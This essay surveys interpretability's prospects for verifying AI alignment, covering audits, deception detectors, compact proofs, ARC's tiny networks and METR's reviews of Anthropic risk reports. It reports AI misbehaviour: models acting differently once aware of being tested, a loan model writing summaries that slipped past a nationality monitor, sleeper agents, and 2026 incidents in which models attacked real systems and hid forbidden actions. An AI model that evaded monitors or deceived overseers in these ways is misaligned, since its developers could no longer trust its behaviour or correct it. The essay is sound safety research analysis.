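In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to be able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Progress toward this goal is hard to measure because researchers would need to know how many problems a model has in total, and they know this only for faults they planted themselves. Even for planted faults, the auditing games produced mixed results. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still lists how well people can look inside a model among the things that determine whether they lose control of it.

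Google DeepMind's team gave up its most ambitious aim earlier. The podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was probably dead. That December, Nanda and his colleagues explained what they would do instead, arguing that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach but that partial understanding had already proved useful.

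Their main example was Anthropic's suppression of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised the model's rate of misbehaviour on alignment tests from 0% to roughly 8%. Anthropic's researchers didn't need a full account of the network to learn that the 0% was misleading. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better at this than a simple steering direction.

The DeepMind team was also critical of its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It had judged SAEs mainly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how to infer from a lower error what SAEs were good for. The team now wants each project to have a proxy task, an objective test chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal. It tries to find out within two weeks whether a research direction is working.

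Some replies objected that important science doesn't happen this way. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Others answered that most progress comes from incremental work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risks from AI. The DeepMind researchers conceded that undirected research might produce the biggest insights and that some of the field should pursue it. They disagreed about how much of the field should do so, but thought undirected research already attracted more people than its value justified.

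A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability welcomed the announcement but complained that the outcome had been foreseeable for years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the compromise combines the worst of both approaches. In its account, researchers take on the extra work of studying a model's internals, then have to beat black-box methods that don't require it, so work survives by winning that comparison rather than by producing understanding. The post uses NLAs as an example, since their descriptions can be false and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which claim.

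AuditBench supports part of this argument, because its best tools were black-box. But whether a method wins such comparisons matters when deciding how to audit a model next month, and the Sonnet 4.5 result suggests that internal methods can do better when a model behaves differently in tests. The post's argument is stronger against using proxy tasks to decide which basic research should continue, since a method could be informative long before it is competitive.

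Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey wrote on December 3, 2026 that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team changed direction partly because Anthropic needed people who could investigate and publicly explain incidents in which models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

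Anthropic still does basic research, and Lindsey's list includes the science of how models think and generalise. His team also works differently from DeepMind's. According to Smith and colleagues, it tends to start from a puzzling behaviour and try many methods until it understands it. The team uses objective tasks mostly to check its results at the end, and is wary of letting them guide the research. Both teams use the same Sonnet 4.5 experiment as an example of good work, so they disagree more about how to find such results than about what counts as one.

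On November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced pilots with four outside organisations, Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's platform to analyse model internals, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". OpenAI names its own researchers as the primary audience, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

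Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and the description fits a debugging service better than an independent assessment. That arrangement may be more useful for getting internal methods into training, since the people who receive the findings can change the training run, but it gives outsiders less assurance. OpenAI's interest seems to have grown out of the summer's incidents. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches.

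### What outsiders can examine

To study open models, outsiders can download Anthropic's circuit-tracing software, trained NLAs for several popular models, and code to train more NLAs. In October 2026, Anthropic released an improved Jacobian lens called J++, along with ready-made lenses and an online demonstration on the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

The original lens averages its tables over many positions in many texts, and some positions contribute mostly noise. J++ sorts activations into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster and combines the tables using learned weights, which mostly discard bad clusters. Suppose three clusters are the same size, and one table entry is 1.0 in the first, 1.2 in the second and −4 in the third, which is noisy. The plain average is −0.6, which has the wrong sign. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 1.1. J++ still produces one table per layer, so it takes no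 more compute to use than the original, and in Anthropic's tests it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

Open weights also let researchers check other people's safety claims. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through "unlearning", training intended to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who only asked the models questions could easily have mistaken hidden knowledge for removed knowledge.

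Researchers can do more when a model's training data is open as well as its weights. Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes both, described in September 2026 how Goodfire had used its materials. Goodfire predicted how preference training would change a model, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes that kept the training's other benefits. Investigators of a closed model can attempt this work only if the developer gives them the training data.

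Evaluators of closed models get only the access they can negotiate. In September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to give embedded evaluators "employee-level" access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can work with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, using some of their own tools. They can also read raw chains of thought, selected alignment evaluations and many transcripts from training. The published terms don't mention activations or weights. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse, and will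 report what it requested and received.

Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. If it found a serious fault in one, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full findings.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access that includes selected training checkpoints and training data. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether this happens in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can sample from its checkpoints. Sampling produces text, so this is black-box access unless OpenAI grants more. These arrangements should reveal much more than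 testing a finished product from outside, but another team couldn't repeat an analysis without OpenAI's permission.

### What official measures ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to addressing model internals. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give evaluation teams adequate access to a model, including its activations and gradients where appropriate. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but it doesn't require evidence from a model's internals. Neither measure prescribes an interpretability method or an acceptable error rate for one.

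OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of its commitments under a federal agreement called the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but points out that the pilot falls short of what Altman had separately promised. For now, developers mostly decide how much of a closed model's activations an outside evaluator can see.

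## What verifying alignment from internals would require

Even with full access to a model's weights, activations and training data, evaluators would have to show that no mechanism for deceiving its developers operates on any relevant input before they could verify that it will not deceive them. This is harder than showing that the model has such a mechanism, which only requires finding one. A search that finds nothing is evidence that no such mechanism operates only if it would probably have found one that was there.

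### What a sound argument would need

Verifying alignment from internals would have to start with a definition of the bad behaviour precise enough to settle disputed cases. Printing a particular password is easy to define, but deception is harder. In their 2025 paper on evaluating deception detectors, Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides who gets a loan. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or may only have picked up a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. Anyone who wants to verify that a model is not deceptive has to decide whether such a habit counts as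 deception.

Researchers would then need an account of the computation that includes everything that could produce the behaviour. NLAs leave 20 to 40% of the variance in a model's activations unexplained, and a mechanism that operates only in rare situations might account for very little of that unexplained variance. An account that looks complete can also be wrong, since several explanations can pass the same intervention tests.

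The account would have to hold for every relevant input, and there are far too many to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A random sample can put a limit on the average failure rate. If a developer tests 10,000 random conversations and sees no failures, the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. In a service with a million conversations a day, that still allows about 300 failures a day. This limit holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use and nobody is choosing inputs to make it fail.

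Developers can currently discover a jailbreak only by finding an input that works. Amodei wrote in 2025 that if interpretability let developers look inside the model, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks".

The conclusion would also have to hold after the model or its use changes. Fine-tuning alters the weights and can change the causal effects of individual features. Developers also give models new tools and longer tasks without retraining them, which leads to inputs that the original argument may not cover. These changes are a less serious problem if the argument is a calculation that a computer can repeat on new weights than if it relies on attribution graphs, which experts would have to draw and read again.

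Nobody has met all these requirements for a large language model. Developers can still audit a model and, if they find nothing, ask how much that should reassure them.

### How much a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 10% of models like the one under test are misaligned, and that an audit catches 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are misaligned, and 40 of these pass the audit, as do 855 of the other 900. Of the 895 models that pass, 40 are misaligned, so a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 4.5%.

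In general, the probability after a clean result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

where *p* is the probability before the audit, *d* is the detection rate and *a* is the false alarm rate. The table keeps *p* at 10% and *a* at 5% and varies the detection rate.

| Misaligned models caught | Probability of misalignment after a clean result | Probability after a flag |
|---|---|---|
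| 10% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 69% |

An audit that catches only 10% of misaligned models is still useful when it raises a flag, because the flag nearly doubles the probability that the model is misaligned. If the audit raises no flag, the developer learns almost nothing. For that result to bring the probability below 1%, the audit would have to catch more than 91% of misaligned models.

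The 10% starting figure is an assumption, and people who disagree about it before an audit will mostly still disagree afterwards. Research could measure the detection rate, though. In the auditing games described earlier, automated auditors' success rates ranged from under 15% to nearly 60%, but researchers had planted the faults. For a hidden goal that a model acquired by itself and is trying to conceal, the detection rate could be anywhere in the table's range.

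### Why the detection rate is unknown

To measure how often a detector catches deception, researchers need cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have such cases for strategic deception.

Part of the difficulty is telling whether a model misleads strategically or by reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without intending to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without considering what its owner believes. But a poker player who bluffs is acting on what they think the opponent believes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a habit. Researchers can run similar tests on a model by changing the information it is given about its audience.

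It isn't clear which kind of deception the usual test cases contain. Sleeper agents may only be carrying out a conditioned response to their trigger. If so, the probes that detected them almost perfectly might not detect a model that schemes. A detector that works on real scheming might also fail on sleeper agents, and a researcher who tested it on them would wrongly reject it.

Many other test cases rely on role-play, which may involve no intention to mislead. In one from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it wrote its reply like a novel, describing the agent's posture as "ramrod straight". When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it very often answered AI safety researcher or machine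 learning engineer. It seldom gave these answers for prompts from real users.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, expecting it to lie about its identity. In the MASK scenarios, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly. With the Qwen prompt, however, the researchers found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, and they concluded that it probably believed this. If so, a benchmark that labelled these answers as lies would penalise a detector for correctly classifying them as sincere.

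The obvious workarounds only partly solve these problems. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes are false, rather than for an intention to deceive, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could also take labels from the chain of thought, which are fairly clear when the model writes out a plan to deceive someone. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so it can't show whether a detector works on cases that a reader of the text would miss. It has also become less useful since 2025 because the newest models write down less of their reasoning.

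Smith and colleagues had been optimistic about training false beliefs into model organisms, so that researchers would know what the model believed and when it was lying. But this training sometimes fails, especially if the belief is implausible, and researchers have to question the model and observe its behaviour to check whether it worked. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they lose much of the evidence that the model holds it. It may be better to implant beliefs that affect other behaviour, as with the model that denied knowing a user's gender but chose feminine forms in French.

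Real incidents are at least as hard to label as artificial ones. After the 2026 attacks on real systems, Anthropic could not determine whether Mythos 5 had believed its own statements that the targets were simulated.

Even with perfect labels, a detector can work only if deceptive acts have something in common inside the network. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can recognise the pattern, but the program may contain nothing that represents it, because it finds each move through a separate search. They don't think language models work quite this way, but the example shows that a regular pattern of behaviour doesn't need a shared internal cause.

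Existing detectors might still work on strategic deception, since a probe trained on simple lies could generalise to it well. But researchers couldn't demonstrate this, and a developer would want a demonstration before using a probe's score to decide whether to delay a release.

### Nanda's argument and the case for imperfect checks

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) gives up his earlier view that looking inside models is the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. The argument for that view was that a deceptive model can write whatever its developers want to read, but faking the computation that produces the text should be much harder.

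Nanda accepts the criticism of black-box methods but thinks it also applies to interpretability. Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to compare their results with, and they can't easily prove that something is absent. Researchers who find no circuit for deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or 99.99%. He suggests "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that any current approach will achieve this for systems far more intelligent than people. In a later interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he again said he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and that he didn't expect anything else to either.

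One reply to *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception it contained. Another commenter answered that existing explanations accounted for perhaps 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that they were meant to explain. An SAE's reconstruction may also look like a list of labelled features, but the exact strengths of those features can carry information that is missing from the labels. Running only the "understood" part could therefore still include the unwanted mechanism.

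Another objection is that black-box techniques that get a model organism to confess might work less well on a real product, because companies put far more training into making a model's replies sound friendly and honest than researchers put into a model organism. The product's internals might remain comparatively revealing. This is a reasonable worry about AuditBench, where the best tools were black-box. But activations can also become misleading if developers select models based on detector results.

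Nanda recommends combining many imperfect checks, with interpretability supplying what he calls a "de-correlated signal". If the checks fail independently, each one a model passes makes misalignment less likely. In the earlier example, one audit catches 60% of misaligned models, and a model that passes it has a 4.5% probability of being misaligned. With a second, independent audit of the same quality, 16 of the 100 misaligned models and 812 of the 900 others pass both, so the probability falls to 1.9%. A third such audit lowers it to 0.8%.

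But suppose that 20 of the 100 misaligned models conceal their misalignment well enough to pass every check, and each check catches three-quarters of the other 80. Each check still catches 60% of the misaligned models, so researchers who test it alone would see no difference. After two clean results, the probability that a model is misaligned is now 3.0%, and no number of further checks of this kind can bring it below 2%.

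Checks that fail for different reasons are therefore worth more than additional checks of the same type. An activation oracle and an NLA are trained differently, but both are language models reading the same activations, and both may guess from the surrounding text. A behavioural test and a probe have less in common. Anthropic's misuse probe and text classifiers make partly different mistakes, but the evidence for this came from jailbreaks, which researchers can label. For concealed misalignment, researchers would need labelled cases to measure how correlated the checks' mistakes are, just as they do to measure the detection rate.

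Some researchers in AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, prefer to rely on what a model cannot do rather than on reading its intentions. One commenter gave this preference as the reason control research usually assumes detection methods will fail. If a model can't carry out an attack without a monitor noticing, the developer doesn't have to know whether it wants to. This assurance ends if the model becomes able to evade the monitor.

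### Turning an explanation into a proof

A mathematical proof could in principle close the gap that audits leave, because it covers every input. But proofs about neural networks tend to be either far too long or too weak to be useful. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding a network's mechanism makes better proofs possible.

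Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward component. The head paid more attention to larger numbers and copied whatever it attended to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4. If the numbers are 20 and 15, the 20 gets about 450 times as much attention, so the model outputs 20.

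The goal was to prove that a model's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number *b*. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can run the model on all of them and find its exact accuracy. Shorter proofs use the explanation to avoid most of this computation. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it, and its tightness by how close *b* comes to the true accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

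| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only combinations of three values | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation of the attention head | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the explanation with cruder limits on the errors | 2 to 4 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the input 5, 12, 40, 7, for example, the largest number is 40 and the last is 7. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs built from 40, 7 and one other value, such as 5, 5, 40, 7 and 12, 12, 40, 7, then it must also be right on 5, 12, 40, 7. The computer therefore only has to check combinations of three values instead of four, which makes the proof about four million times shorter. The accuracy it guarantees is lower by fewer than five percentage points.

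The even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with the simplified version in the explanation. For example, they treat attention as depending only on the size of a number, which is almost but not exactly true. The proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was generally tighter for models that matched the simplified description more closely.

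This makes a proof a demanding test of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers can apply this test to any causal explanation, however they found it, because a vague or inaccurate one will produce a weak bound or a long proof. Since the bound covers all inputs, researchers can't pass by choosing favourable examples, as they can with an intervention test.

The method can also be reused after retraining. Gross and colleagues developed their explanation on one model, then applied the same proof strategies to 150 others trained from different random weights, recalculating the bound for each. A developer with such a strategy for a large model could do the same after every round of fine-tuning. The bound would always be valid, but it would become useless if the new model no longer worked as the explanation described.

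The main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger models is that errors add up. Suppose 100 parts of a network each differ from their explanation by up to 0.01, and the model gives the right answer as long as the total error stays below 0.5. If the errors point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 0.1 or less. But unless we can show why they cancel, the proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way and totaling 1.0, so it fails even though the model works. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices involved in attention separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation.

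Even a successful proof of this kind falls well short of what safety would require. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 17 million inputs, and the proof doesn't show which inputs they are. For a behaviour that must never occur, the developer would need a bound very close to 100%. The task, outputting the largest number, is also unusually easy to specify. To prove that a model is honest, someone would first have to define honesty in terms a computer could check.

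### How hard it is to find the mechanism

Researchers have to find a mechanism before they can use it in a proof. A network with 100 components has about 10³⁰ subsets that might form a circuit. A computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. The exhaustive searches that found thousands of valid circuits were possible only because the networks, or the parts researchers searched, were very small.

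A cleverer search can skip most subsets, but there are limits to how much this can help in general. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour, are computationally intractable in the worst case, and that many of these are intractable even to approximate. These theorems concern the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be much easier. Attribution patching, for example, often finds good circuits quickly. But verification needs a guarantee that nothing outside the circuit matters, and attribution patching doesn't provide one.

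### The Alignment Research Center and its tiny networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to avoid the problem of worst-case errors by settling for estimates. A mechanistic estimate, in ARC's terms, is a prediction of a network's behaviour derived from its weights rather than from running it on examples. Researchers making such an estimate can assume that unexplained errors partly cancel, as they usually do. The estimate offers less certainty than a proof but might be possible for much larger networks.

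Estimates of this kind would be most valuable for rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, describes methods that estimate such probabilities from a model's internals and did better than naive sampling. ARC has since proposed the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that anything people can estimate by running a network on random inputs, they can estimate at least as well from the network's structure with the same amount of computation.

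To see how far this is from working on trained networks, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters. It has put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters but does not fully understand it.

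The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and has to identify the smaller of two numbers. The researchers proved from the weights that its decision depends on comparing the two numbers after multiplying each by a constant. The constants vary with the signs and relative sizes of the numbers. In the cases where a mistake is possible, the two constants differ by only about 1 part in 2,000, so the model goes wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. From this, the researchers predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. A comparable estimate from running the model would have taken tens of thousands of samples.

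ARC also defines full understanding by counting coincidences in bits. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative, for instance, adds one bit because the result could have gone either way. For the 10-parameter model, the explanation required 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing pairs of constants, and about 22 for finding that two further pairs were almost equal. If this total of about 40 bits is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the model, nothing surprising is left to explain. ARC thinks the total plausibly meets this condition.

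The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons and finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. Several of them track the largest number so far, leaving out one input. This is useful because leaving out an input changes the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. Using the same idea, the researchers built a network by hand that was right 99% of the time.

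Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to anything in its handmade network. It also could not use its partial explanation to estimate the model's accuracy well. Running the model on only 10,000 random lists typically measures its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match that precision by analyzing the weights with the same amount of computation, and has set this as a public challenge.

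Gemma 3 27B has more than 60 million times as many parameters as the 16-neuron network. Size isn't a perfect measure of difficulty, and a large language model might have a cleaner structure than a tiny network that has to squeeze a task into so few neurons. But a language model can also easily find the second-largest number in a list, so a full explanation of the model would have to include how it does this, along with everything else it can do.

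ARC later moved to networks with random weights, where the mathematics is easier. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes algorithms that estimate properties of a network's behaviour directly from its weights. An MLP is made up of layers like a transformer's feed-forward component. ARC also used the estimates to train one network to imitate another, although this did not outperform ordinary training. It hopes that good estimates for frontier models would make it possible to catch deceptive alignment during training. But random networks contain none of the learned structure that would make a model deceptive, so success on them doesn't yet address the difficulty that stopped ARC at 432 parameters.

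ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. An algorithm could calculate that a model will almost never take some action, yet produce no explanation that a person could read. That would be enough for verification. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the programme an ambitious bet and expects the team to grow rapidly.

AI systems may also change how quickly this work proceeds. Nanda's pessimism does not cover this possibility, because he does not feel able to predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research would find. Proofs are a natural task for them, since a computer can check a formal proof regardless of who or what wrote it. A developer could therefore rely on a proof from a model it did not trust, as long as the developer had stated the theorem. Even with a better prover, the developer would still have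 to supply that statement, and the prover could not prove a tight bound for a network whose errors cancel for no reason that anyone can express briefly.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

Without proofs, developers combine whatever evidence they have into a written argument. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a detailed example. Its 186 pages cover three kinds of catastrophic risk, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that misalignment gets the most formal treatment.

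Anthropic claims that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. This fits the problem of covering all inputs, because an audit has many chances to notice misalignment that is always present but may have none to notice misalignment that appears only in an unusual situation. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

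In METR's review of this argument, published in October, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

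In terms of the earlier calculation, METR was saying that the detection rate might be low. A clean result for this model is weak evidence if the same assessment would probably have cleared a more dangerous one. Some material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR more doubtful, because the examples suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

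METR calls its review relatively lightweight, and its staff did not test the models themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

METR (2026) had raised the same doubt in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the model's awareness of being tested could have weakened it. Anthropic's steering experiment had only partly suppressed that awareness.

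A safety argument that rests on limited capabilities becomes weaker as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, this time with access to extensive non-public data. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If a future model could successfully attack its developer, the case for its safety would have to depend much more on showing that it would not try, which is the part METR found inadequate.

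Other developers rely on a similar mix of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, along with the shortcomings of each. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra also warns that plans for outsiders to verify companies' safety claims may be premature, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute.
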